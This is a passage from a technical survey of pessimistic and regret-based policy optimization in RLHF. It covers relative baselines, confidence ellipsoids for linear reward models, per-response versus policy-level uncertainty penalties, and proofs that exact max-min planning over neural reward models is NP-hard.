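For the true value function of $\pi$, the inconsistency is zero and the first term is a positive constant times the true advantage of $\pi$ over $\mu$. The minimizing $f$ can only lower this term. When $\pi=\mu$, the first term is zero for every $f$. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as $\mu$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$, provided the classes contain the true value functions and $\mu$ itself. At $\lambda=0$, the method imitates the data without using the rewards. With finite data, the guarantee holds up to an error that vanishes as the data grows, as long as $\lambda$ grows more slowly than the number of records.

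Cheng and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. On one dataset for a one-legged hopper, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10, while an absolute version did so only in a narrow range. With $\lambda$ tuned separately for each version, ATAC scored 111.9 on a mix of medium and expert hopper data, compared with 46.5 for the absolute version and 64.7 for the behaviour policy. On other datasets the two versions were close, and on a few the absolute one was better.

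The guarantee failed on datasets built from human demonstrations. On one, a pen-handling task, ATAC scored 53.1 and the behaviour policy scored 207.8. No other method that Cheng and colleagues compared improved on the demonstrations either. They suspect that the demonstrators' actions depended on the history, a dependence the policy class could not represent.

Zhan and colleagues call the similarity between FREEHAND and ATAC "superficial" because Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline to make ATAC robust to the choice of $\lambda$, although their data didn't require one. Subtracting a baseline gives both methods the same safety property, but it is necessary only with comparisons. With observed rewards, it improves a criterion that already works.

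### The case for regret

Shifting the reward also leaves regret unchanged, so regret suits comparison data without anyone having to pick a baseline. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that regret is the better criterion for RLHF because worst-case value is too conservative. Minimizing worst-case regret is computationally hard in general, but they choose a set of rewards that makes it tractable. For each prompt, the set contains every list of rewards whose total absolute difference from the learned rewards $\hat r$ is at most a budget $\tau$.

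With this set, the lowest value of a policy occurs when the whole budget goes to lowering its most likely response. The largest regret occurs when the whole budget goes to raising one response that the policy gives too little probability. The two criteria therefore lead to

$$\max_\pi\Big[\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\tau\max_i\pi_i\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\Big[\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\tau\pi_i)\Big].$$

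The penalty on the left depends only on how concentrated the policy is, while the one on the right also depends on which responses have high learned rewards. If three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and the budget is 0.5, the absolute criterion splits the probability equally between the first two. The regret criterion gives them 70% and 30%.

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy gets at least as much true reward as the absolute policy whenever the learned rewards rank all responses correctly. But this condition excludes the most worrying case, because overoptimization is harmful where the learned ranking is wrong.

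Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters against a learned reward model, without a KL penalty, and judged it with a larger reward model. At its best checkpoint, the regret method improved the larger model's score by 1.43, averaged over five runs. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, which optimized the learned reward alone, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and the absolute criterion reached 0.79. A simpler version of the regret method reached 1.17, less than either standard algorithm, so the gain depends on the implementation as well as the criterion. They also recommend tuning the method's settings with the stronger reward model, which developers do not have when the true judges are people.

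These results favour regret over absolute pessimism, but the experiments did not include a relative criterion with a fixed baseline. As the uncertainty budget grows, a policy under such a criterion returns to its baseline, whereas Wang and colleagues' policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, most of which are nonsense for a language model.

Using regret also gives up the safety property. In the three-response example, the regret policy answers c 64% of the time because c might be much better than a. If the true advantages over b are 0.85 for a and −0.5 for c, which the comparisons allow, the regret policy scores −0.01 relative to b and the relative policy scores 0.77. If c's true advantage is 3 instead, the regret policy scores 2.23 and the relative policy scores 0.97. Someone who can tolerate the first outcome may prefer regret, but it is an odd choice for a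 developer whose main worry is a reward model that overrates untested responses.

The theoretical guarantee also changes. Wang and colleagues bound the regret by how much the best policy differs from every other policy that could be optimal under some reward model in the set, relative to how often the data contain the responses where they differ. Responses that two policies give equally often don't add to the difference between them, so this bound can be tighter than the absolute one. But it requires the data to cover many possible competitors, while Theorem 1 requires coverage of only one target.

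### Which baseline to use

Three baselines are practical for the relative criterion: the distribution of all responses in the dataset, the distribution of preferred responses, and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, which is trained to imitate example answers and is usually the starting point for RLHF.

Zhan and colleagues recommend $\mu_1$ or $\mu_0$, so that the policy is at least as good as the data. You don't need to know either distribution exactly, because you can average the reward over the responses in the dataset instead, which adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$.

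The preferred responses are a stricter baseline than all responses in the data because their expected reward is higher. If two responses differ in reward by $z$, the winner's expected reward under the Bradley–Terry model exceeds the pair's average by $\tfrac{z}{2}(2\sigma(z)-1)$, which is 0.23 for a gap of 1 and 0.76 for a gap of 2. In the three-response example, both baselines lead to nearly the same policy, which chooses a about 95% of the time and c about 5%. This policy's guaranteed advantage is 0.22 over all responses in the data and 0.13 over the preferred ones.

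Using the SFT model as the baseline gives the guarantee that developers may care about most, that training did not make the model worse. The SFT model can also respond to new prompts, whereas a dataset only has responses to the prompts it contains. But when the comparisons come from other models, as in many public datasets, they may provide little information about the SFT model's own responses, so few departures from those responses have a clearly positive worst-case advantage.

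A KL penalty also affects the choice. Suppose the objective is the worst-case advantage minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})$. The baseline then scores $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm base}\|\pi_{\rm ref})$ instead of zero, and the safety property weakens to

$$V(\hat\pi;r^*)-V(\pi_{\rm base};r^*)\;\ge\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm base}\|\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

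If the SFT model is both the baseline and the reference policy, the last term is zero and the guarantee does not weaken. If the baseline is the preferred responses, and both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, choosing the winner can at most double any response's probability. The divergence is then at most $\log 2$, which weakens the guarantee by no more than 0.07 at $\beta=0.1$, so preferred responses are a good default. If people or other models wrote the responses, the divergence has no such limit, and the SFT model is the safer baseline.

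## Solving the exact problem when rewards are linear

The guarantees so far assume that we can find the max-min policy. We can when the reward is a linear function of known features, because the inner minimum then has a formula and the outer maximum is a convex optimization problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) works out this case and calls the method pessimistic MLE (maximum likelihood estimation).

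### From comparisons to an ellipsoid

A linear reward model has the form $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ maps a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ to a vector of $d$ features, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. In a language model, the features are usually the output of the network with its last layer removed. Zhu and colleagues assume that $\phi$ is fixed, that the feature vectors have Euclidean length at most $L$, and that the weights have Euclidean length at most $B$ and sum to zero.

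The reward difference in the $i$-th comparison is $\theta\cdot z_i$, where $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l)$, so fitting $\theta$ is ordinary logistic regression. The data covariance

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i z_i^\top$$

records the directions in which the compared responses differed. Write $\|u\|_A = \sqrt{u^\top A u}$ for the length of a vector $u$ as measured by a matrix $A$. Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

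$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences the class allows ($1/\kappa$ in the earlier notation). The small number $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ that is long in directions where few of the compared responses differed.

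The proof bounds the distance from the minimizer of the average negative log-likelihood to the true weights $\theta^*$ by the gradient at $\theta^*$ divided by the curvature. The curvature is at least $\gamma\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$. The gradient is an average of $N$ independent terms with mean zero, so its squared length, measured by the inverse covariance, is of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/N$.

Rankings fit the same scheme, since a ranking of $K$ responses adds $K(K-1)/2$ feature differences to the covariance, one for each pair. OpenAI split rankings into pairs when it trained InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting works, but its estimates have a larger variance in large samples than those from maximizing the likelihood of the whole ranking.

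The radius has a weakness: $\gamma$ is part of the set's definition, whereas $\kappa$ appeared only in the analysis of the likelihood set. One can get a tighter ellipsoid by approximating the log-likelihood near its maximum:

$$\ell(\theta)\approx\ell(\hat\theta)-\tfrac12\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_H^2,\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma'(\hat\theta\cdot z_i)\,z_iz_i^\top.$$

The information matrix $H$ weights each comparison by the slope at the fitted reward difference instead of by the smallest possible slope. A slack of $\zeta$ then corresponds to a radius of $\sqrt{2\zeta}$.

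In the running example, a beat b in 70 of 100 comparisons and c beat b in 3 of 4. The two weights are the advantages of a and c over b, estimated at 0.85 and 1.10. The information is $100\times0.7\times0.3=21$ for a and $4\times0.75\times0.25=0.75$ for c, and the slack of 2 gives a radius of 2. If the class allowed reward differences of up to 3, $1/\gamma$ would be 22. The corresponding factor for a under $H$ is $1/\sqrt{0.21}$, or 2.2, so the ellipsoid with the proven radius is about ten times as wide in that direction, apart from constants. However, the tighter set's coverage is only approximate, especially with four comparisons.

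### The worst case in closed form

Let $A$ be the matrix that defines the ellipsoid and $\omega$ its radius. For a policy $\pi$, let

$$g(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,\phi(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\,\phi(x,y)\big]$$

be the expected feature difference from the baseline. The policy's advantage over the baseline is $\theta\cdot g(\pi)$. To find its minimum over the ellipsoid, write $\theta=\hat\theta+A^{-1/2}w$, where $w$ can be any vector of length at most $\omega$. The advantage becomes $\hat\theta\cdot g(\pi)+w\cdot A^{-1/2}g(\pi)$, which is lowest when $w$ has its full length and points directly against $A^{-1/2}g(\pi)$. Therefore

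$$\min_{\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_A\le\omega}\theta\cdot g(\pi)\;=\;\hat\theta\cdot g(\pi)-\omega\,\|g(\pi)\|_{A^{-1}}.$$

The first term is the estimated advantage and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. The least favourable weights are $\hat\theta-\omega A^{-1}g(\pi)/\|g(\pi)\|_{A^{-1}}$.

If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, this formula gives a lower bound on every policy's true advantage. The formula ignores the limits on the length and sum of the weights, but the bound is still valid because enforcing them would shrink the set, which could raise the minimum but not lower it.

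The outer problem is a concave maximization over a convex set, so every local maximum is a global one. The vector $g(\pi)$ is the policy's average features minus a constant, so it is affine in the response probabilities and its norm is convex. The estimated advantage is also affine, so subtracting the norm from it gives a concave objective. The permitted probabilities form a convex set. If the prompts and responses can be enumerated, the problem is a second-order cone program, which standard software can solve. Subtracting a KL penalty keeps the objective concave.

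Zhu and colleagues write the problem for deterministic policies, which give one response per prompt. This version is harder to solve because the penalty depends on the average features over all prompts, so one would have to search over combinations of responses instead of choosing each separately. Letting the policy randomize removes this difficulty.

### Why the best policy randomizes

In the example, suppose a policy answers a with probability $p_a$ and c with probability $p_c$, and that the baseline is "always b". Its guaranteed advantage is

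$$0.85\,p_a+1.10\,p_c-2\sqrt{\frac{p_a^2}{21}+\frac{p_c^2}{0.75}}.$$

Always answering a has a guarantee of about 0.41, and always answering c has a guarantee of about −1.21. The best policy answers a about 95% of the time and c about 5%, with a guarantee of about 0.43. Using the exact likelihood set gave almost the same policy, with 6% for c and a worst case of 0.44.

A pessimistic policy does better by sometimes choosing c than by always choosing a. The least favourable reward model for "always a" lowers a's advantage to 0.41 but leaves c's at 1.10, because that policy never chooses c. Moving a little probability to c therefore helps. As c's share grows, the least favourable model uses more of its limited departure from the estimate to lower c's advantage. When c's share reaches about 5%, a and c have the same advantage of 0.43, and no further shift helps.

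The squared uncertainties add under the square root, so a 5% share of c adds only 0.003 to the sum, compared with 0.043 from a. An investor who splits money between two risky assets benefits in the same way. The best policy never answers b, because halving the departure from the baseline would halve both the estimated advantage and the penalty, and therefore the guarantee.

### The guarantee and a case where greed fails

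The three-line argument from the previous section, applied to the ellipsoid, gives

$$V(\pi_{\rm tar};r^*)-V(\hat\pi;r^*)\;\le\;2\,\omega\,\|g(\pi_{\rm tar})\|_{A^{-1}}$$

for any target policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the general principle: when one maximizes lower confidence bounds, the loss is at most the amount by which one underestimates the best policy. With the radius from Zhu and colleagues and negligible $\lambda$, the bound is of order $\kappa\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/N}$ times $\|g(\pi_{\rm tar})\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}$. This norm is the coverage coefficient for linear rewards.

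As in the general problem, subtracting the baseline's reward removes the part of the reward that comparisons cannot determine. For example, if two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, comparing them gives no information about the first weight, but that weight cancels when the second response is the baseline.

To show what happens without pessimism, Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses and true weights $(-1, 0.1, 0.9)$:

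| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $N-1$ with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $N-1$ with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Response 2 is worse than response 3 but has a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. If response 2 wins, the estimate of the first weight becomes positive once $N$ is large enough for an accurate estimate of the second weight. The greedy policy then chooses response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with response 4. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 cannot correct this mistake, so the greedy policy's expected loss approaches 0.27 as $N$ grows. The theorem's lower bound on the loss is 0.1 for every $N>1$.

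The pessimistic policy, with response 3 as its baseline, converges instead. One comparison provides at most 1/4 unit of information, so at a radius of 2, the penalty for response 1 or 2 is at least 4. The limits on the weights cap their estimated advantage over response 3 at 1.63, so the pessimistic policy gives them almost no probability. Nobody compared response 4 with anything, but it differs from response 3 by $(0,1,0)$, exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, so the $N-1$ comparisons of those two also determine its advantage. After about 1,600 comparisons, its penalty falls to 0.1, which equals its true advantage. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt N$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

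They also prove that no method can improve on the $\sqrt{d/N}$ rate in general. Their construction has $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. At every prompt, the first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve the first response. Every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/N}$ in some case where the coverage norm is at most $\Lambda$. Rewards are small in these cases ($B=1$), so the result leaves open whether the exponential factor $\kappa$ in the upper bound is necessary.

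In the upper bound, only the radius depends on how one estimates the weights. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) uses this to handle labels that a privacy mechanism flips at random or an adversary corrupts. Noisier labels widen the ellipsoid but leave the rest of the argument unchanged. The radius is larger when the corruption comes after the privacy step than before it.

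### Penalizing policies or penalizing responses

The penalty $\omega\|g(\pi)\|_{A^{-1}}$ applies to a whole policy. A simpler method penalizes each response. It replaces the estimated reward with

$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)-\omega\,\|\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_{\rm base}\|_{A^{-1}},$$

where $\bar\phi_{\rm base}$ is the baseline's average feature vector, and then trains on this reward as usual. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse both versions with a KL penalty. The per-response reward doesn't change as the policy changes, so a standard algorithm such as PPO can use it directly.

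The per-response penalty is also more conservative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the norms is at least the norm of the average, so this penalty is never smaller at the same radius. In the example, the penalized rewards are 0.41 for a, 0 for b and −1.21 for c. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is "always a", and its guarantee is 0.02 lower than the mixture's.

The gap can be much larger over many prompts. If there are 100 equally likely prompts, and the uncertainty at each concerns a different weight, with these uncertainties equal and independent, then the policy-level penalty is one tenth of the per-response penalty. This is because no single reward model in the ellipsoid is the worst case for all 100 prompts at once.

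The per-response version also loses the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline, which Xiong and colleagues note holds for the policy-level version. The guarantee requires the baseline to have no penalty, but the per-response version penalizes the baseline unless all its responses have the same features.

This comparison holds the radius fixed, which favours the policy-level penalty. An ellipsoid must contain the true weights in all $d$ directions at once, so its radius grows like $\sqrt d$. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, study confidence sets of other shapes for data with observed rewards. They rescale the weights by $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{1/2}$ and compare the ellipsoid with a box, which limits each rescaled coordinate separately.

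Up to logarithmic factors, the box's guarantee is never worse than the ellipsoid's, and it can be better by a factor of $\sqrt d$ when the target policy's uncertainty lies along a single coordinate. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, that factor is 64. If every response has its own weight, the box amounts to a separate penalty for each response. A per-response penalty with narrow intervals can therefore give a better guarantee than a policy-level penalty with a wide ellipsoid.

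Methods for tasks with several steps often use penalties of the second kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) uses sequences of actions instead of comparisons as data, and assumes that the person who chose the actions took future rewards into account. Its method, DCPPO, first uses maximum likelihood to estimate the long-term values behind these choices. It then recovers the reward by regression and plans backward from the last step, subtracting a penalty for each state and action.

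Choices also reveal only differences in value here, so Li, Yang and Wang assume that one known action has a value of zero in every state. The data need to cover only the optimal policy, and the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. But their bound contains a factor of $e^H$ for a task with $H$ steps, because long-term values can be as large as $H$, and choice probabilities, like the logistic function, become very flat at large values.

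### Language models

The first problem for language models is that the features change. Developers usually update the whole network when they train a reward model, so the reward is not linear in the parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards by using the reward's gradient as the features, but this adds a term from the reward's curvature that does not vanish as $N$ grows. They leave open how to remove it.

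Freezing the features makes the reward model linear again, but the true reward may not be linear in those features. If it isn't, the ellipsoid must also be wide enough to cover the resulting error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out that pessimism needs an upper bound on such an error in advance, and that a worst-case bound can be too crude to be useful.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, take the frozen-feature route. Their method, AdvPO, keeps a trained reward model's last-layer features and lets only the final weights vary within an ellipsoid. During training, it scores each response with the weights that are least favourable to the current policy, so the reward becomes

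$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)-\omega\,\frac{\phi(x,y)^\top A^{-1}g(\pi)}{\|g(\pi)\|_{A^{-1}}}.$$

Under this formula, a response loses reward if it moves the policy's average further in the direction of $g(\pi)$, as measured by $A^{-1}$, and gains reward if it moves the average back, so an unusual response does not necessarily lose reward. Zhang and colleagues report improvements over standard PPO and over methods that penalize individual responses, using human-assisted evaluation on dialogue and summarization data.

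Their theory has two gaps. It assumes an infinitely wide network, and their matrix adds up the features of individual responses instead of the differences between paired responses' features. If both responses in every comparison share a feature, the feature's weight appears well known under this matrix, even though the comparisons provide no information about it. Subtracting the features of reference responses, as AdvPO does, helps only if the policy's responses share that feature too.

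The covariance matrix is manageable for the last layer alone, where 4,096 features give about 17 million entries. Treating all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model as uncertain would require about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

Finally, there are too many responses to list: about $10^{470}$ of length 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. The policy therefore has to be a neural network, and an objective that is concave in the response probabilities is generally not concave in the network's parameters. Training also has to estimate $g(\pi)$ from samples. The norm of a sample mean overestimates the norm of the true mean in expectation, so small batches overstate the policy-level penalty. With one response per batch, the estimate is exactly the per-response penalty.

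## Why the exact problem is hard for neural reward models

When rewards are linear, the worst case has a formula. A neural reward model has none. Write $r_w$ for a network with weights $w$. Finding the reward model that is least favourable to a policy $\pi$ then means solving

$$\min_{w}\;\big[V(\pi;r_w)-V(\pi_{\rm base};r_w)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(r_w)\ge\ell(\hat r)-\zeta.$$

Developers already search over network weights whenever they train a reward model. The exact max-min problem is harder because it requires many searches for the worst plausible reward model, and the result of each is harder to trust than the result of ordinary training.

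### Where the difficulty comes from

The inner minimization is convex in the reward function $r$ whenever the reward class is convex, because the objective is linear in $r$ and the log-likelihood is concave in $r$. But a neural reward model is trained by adjusting its weights, and both the objective and the constraint are generally non-convex in the weights, so a gradient method can stop at a local minimum.

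For example, suppose a prompt has two responses, b and s. The baseline is "always b", which has a reward of 0, and nobody has compared s with anything. The reward model gives s the reward

$$r_w(s)=1.5-\tfrac14\big(|w_1-w_2|+|w_2-w_3|+|w_3-w_4|+|w_4-w_1|\big),$$

with all weights between −1 and 1. A small network of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$, can compute this, since $|z|=\max(0,z)+\max(0,-z)$. All weights fit the data equally well. At $w=(1,1,-1,-1)$, the reward of s is 0.5, and no small change to the weights lowers it. A search that stops there suggests that s beats b even in the worst case. But at $w=(1,-1,1,-1)$ the reward of s is −0.5, so the max-min policy is "always b".

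An incomplete search always errs in this direction, making a policy look safer than it is.

Checking whether a reward model belongs to the set requires $\ell(\hat r)$, the highest log-likelihood in the class, but training may stop at a model whose log-likelihood is lower by some amount $g$. This error is less harmful because using the lower value is the same as using a slack of $\zeta+g$. The set still contains the true reward if it did before, and the policy is only more cautious than intended. Each check also takes a pass through the data, which means computing 200,000 rewards for 100,000 comparisons.

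The search also has to be repeated whenever the policy changes, because the least favourable reward model depends on the policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes version-space methods for ordinary offline reinforcement learning that need a different set of models for each policy. With comparisons, the set stays the same, but the least favourable model in it still changes. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c and a slack of 2, the least favourable model for "always a" gives a and c advantages of 0.42 and 1.10 over b, so a policy trained on that model switches to c. The least favourable model for "always c" gives them advantages of 0.85 and −1.00, so a policy trained on that model switches back to a. Training on one fixed worst case at a time would keep alternating between a and c without reaching the mixture of 94% a and 6% c that solves the problem.

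One could avoid searching over weights by checking every reward model in a finite list of candidates. But 100 prompts with two plausible rankings each already give $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$ candidates. Although the statistical theory allows a list this long, because it adds only about 69 to the slack, nobody can check that many reward models.

### What has been proved

Several papers call the exact problem hard without proving it. Zhan and colleagues do so in a remark about FREEHAND's planning step, then turn to a version they can implement. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues write that methods based on the most pessimistic reward in a confidence region have intractable components. Cen and colleagues say the same of standard confidence intervals when the policy can be any network. Huang and colleagues say that one cannot implement the abstract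 pessimistic algorithms directly without departing from their theory or making unrealistic assumptions. No published theorem appears to prove that max-min planning over a likelihood set built from comparisons is hard.

For simple networks, however, a short argument supplies one. It shows that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every case would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Take any graph with $m$ edges, give each node $i$ a weight $w_i$ between −1 and 1, and let

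$$r_w(s)=c-\frac1m\sum_{(i,j)}|w_i-w_j|,$$

where the sum runs over the edges. The example above used a square with $c=1.5$. The sum is convex in the weights, so it is largest at a corner of the permitted region, where every weight is 1 or −1. Such a corner divides the nodes into two groups, and each edge between the groups adds 2 to the sum. The lowest possible reward for s is therefore $c-2K/m$, where $K$ is the largest number of edges that any division can cut.

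The max-min policy is "always s" if $c$ is above $2K/m$ and "always b" if it is below. An algorithm that finds this policy for every graph and every $c$ could therefore compute $K$. Computing $K$ is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The planning step is thus NP-hard for small ReLU networks, even with one prompt, two responses and data that every reward model fits equally well.

The reward class in this argument is convex, since the reward of s can take every value between $c-2K/m$ and $c$, but finding the lower end of that interval is hard. A convex reward class can therefore still be hard to search when a network describes it.

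The max-min problem is much easier when the rewards come as an explicit list or a simple region. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, consider a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. Each placement of the sensors gives a different cost for each location. For a list of reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the corresponding problem is

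$$\max_{\pi,\,z}\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\pi;r_j)-V(\pi_{\rm base};r_j)\ge z\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,k.$$

Both sides of each constraint are linear in the policy's probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Adding all weighted averages of the listed models would not change the answer, because a linear function reaches its minimum over those averages at one of the listed models. The length of the list limits this approach. McMahan and colleagues point out that hiding two sensors among 100 positions gives 4,950 cost functions, one for each pair, and that their simpler algorithm would need too much memory to store them all.

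*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) considers rewards in a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities. Linear programming finds the max-min policy here too, by adding the most damaging rewards one at a time. But minimizing the largest regret over the same region is NP-hard, a result that Regan and Boutilier credit to Xu and Mannor.

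The graph shows why regret is harder. Let each edge $(i,j)$ be a prompt with two responses, whose rewards $w_i-w_j$ and $w_j-w_i$ are linear in the weights. A policy that picks at random has an average reward of zero, while the best policy for given weights earns $|w_i-w_j|$ at each prompt. The random policy's largest regret is therefore $2K/m$, so computing it even for this one policy means solving the maximum cut problem. Its lowest average reward, by contrast, is always zero. The absolute values here come from comparing the policy with the best alternative, whereas in the max-min problem above they came from the network. Optimism has a similar difficulty. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that maximizing an uncertainty bonus over policies is NP-hard in general, even with linear rewards.

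Regan and Boutilier measured how quickly regret becomes harder to compute as the reward gains dimensions. Their method first finds every policy that is optimal for at least one reward in the region. In simulated problems with 64 states, there were about 2 such policies on average when the rewards had two dimensions and 6,116 when they had eight. The average time to find them rose from about one second to 22 hours.

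Other kinds of uncertainty can make even the inner minimum hard. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) assumes known rewards but uncertain dynamics, and proves that finding the dynamics that minimize a given policy's advantage over a baseline is NP-hard. A single choice of dynamics has to make the policy do badly and the baseline do well. The problem becomes tractable when the dynamics under the baseline are known, because the baseline's value is then a constant. FREEHAND's version for unknown dynamics avoids this particular obstacle by using a fixed distribution of trajectories as its baseline.

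*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies a learner who judges each action by the least favourable of several possible outcome distributions. Several variations of the linear case are NP-hard, most of them even when the learner knows the correct hypothesis and only has to plan. Learning is at least as hard as planning in these cases, because one could run an efficient learner against a simulated adversary and use the actions it settles on as the plan.

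### Why worst-case hardness says little

Suppose that annotators compare s with b once, and b wins. The maximum-likelihood reward is then the one that gives s the lowest possible reward, so fitting the reward model is itself the maximum cut problem. Ordinary training is therefore NP-hard for the same small networks, yet developers train far larger ones every day. The theorem about planning likewise shows only that no fast algorithm is likely to work in every case, so it doesn't rule out planning in practice.

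A more useful question is how much work planning needs beyond the tasks developers already know how to do. Theorists study this by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that solves a standard task, and counting how often an algorithm calls it. In *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it needs only polynomially many basic operations and oracle calls. One of their oracles solves a classification problem that is NP-hard in the worst case, but they justify assuming it on the grounds that practical algorithms exist for the problem.

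Dann and colleagues also show that an algorithm can use data efficiently without being oracle-efficient. Their example is OLIVE, a method for multi-step tasks. In each round, OLIVE chooses the pair of value function and policy with the highest predicted return among all pairs consistent with the data so far. They prove that making this choice is NP-hard even when there are few enough states to list in a table.

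With such a table, however, the three oracles run in polynomial time. Classification adds up the costs of each action in each state and picks the action with the lowest total, regression fits each entry separately, and the third oracle solves a linear program. If OLIVE needed only polynomially many calls to these oracles, it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. So OLIVE can't be made efficient with these oracles unless P = NP.

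This proof does not carry over to FREEHAND with comparisons of single responses. If there are few enough responses to list their rewards in a table, the max-min problem is convex and therefore tractable. The result also does not rule out other algorithms. Dann and colleagues give an oracle-efficient one, VALOR, for tasks where actions change the hidden state deterministically. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction for pessimistic maximum likelihood, where optimizing over the version space is an extra step for one-step decisions but NP-hard for multi-step ones.

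### Four oracles and the cost of an exact step

Four oracles are relevant to the max-min problem.

A likelihood oracle takes a set of comparisons and returns the reward model in the class that makes them most probable, as ordinary reward-model training does.

A regression oracle takes pairs of responses, each with a numerical target $t_i$ and a weight $q_i\ge0$, and returns the reward model that minimizes $\sum_i q_i\,(r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,y_i')-t_i)^2$.

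A planning oracle takes one fixed reward model and returns the policy with the highest value, with or without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the solution has a formula, but its normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, so developers approximate it by reinforcement learning. Planning can be hard even when fitting rewards is easy. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) constructs reward classes for which standard learning tasks are easy and trying two actions is enough to identify the best one, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best action in all of these classes unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider about as unlikely as P = NP.

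A penalized-likelihood oracle takes the comparisons, a policy $\pi$ and a penalty weight $\eta$, and returns the reward model that minimizes

$$-\frac1N\,\ell(r)+\eta\,\big[V(\pi;r)-V(\pi_{\rm base};r)\big].$$

The inner minimization searches for a reward model that fits the data while giving the policy a low value. In practice, this closely resembles reward-model training. Zhan and colleagues show that one can estimate the gradient from a single comparison between a response from the policy and one from the baseline.

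Finding the exact least favourable model with this last oracle requires the $\eta$ at which the answer's log-likelihood is exactly $\zeta$ below the maximum. A larger $\eta$ never gives a better fit, so bisection can be used, and 20 calls narrow the range by a factor of a million. The right $\eta$ also depends on the policy, so the search has to start again after each policy update. In the example with a slack of 2, it is 0.093 for "always a" and 0.019 for "always c", because far fewer comparisons constrain c's reward. The search also works reliably only for convex reward classes. In other classes, as $\eta$ increases, the answer can jump from a model that fits better than the slack requires to one that fits too poorly, skipping the least favourable model in the set.

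A regression oracle can do the same job if the set limits squared distance from the fitted reward differences instead of the drop in likelihood. For a reward difference $z$ between a response from the policy and one from the baseline, and a large number $B$,

$$\frac{(z+B)^2}{2B}=z+\frac B2+\frac{z^2}{2B}.$$

Regressing $z$ towards the distant target $-B$ is therefore almost the same as minimizing $z$ directly. If reward differences are at most 5 and $B$ is 1,000, the last term is at most 0.0125. One can add such pairs to the real data with a small weight, and again adjust the weight until the answer lies on the edge of the set.

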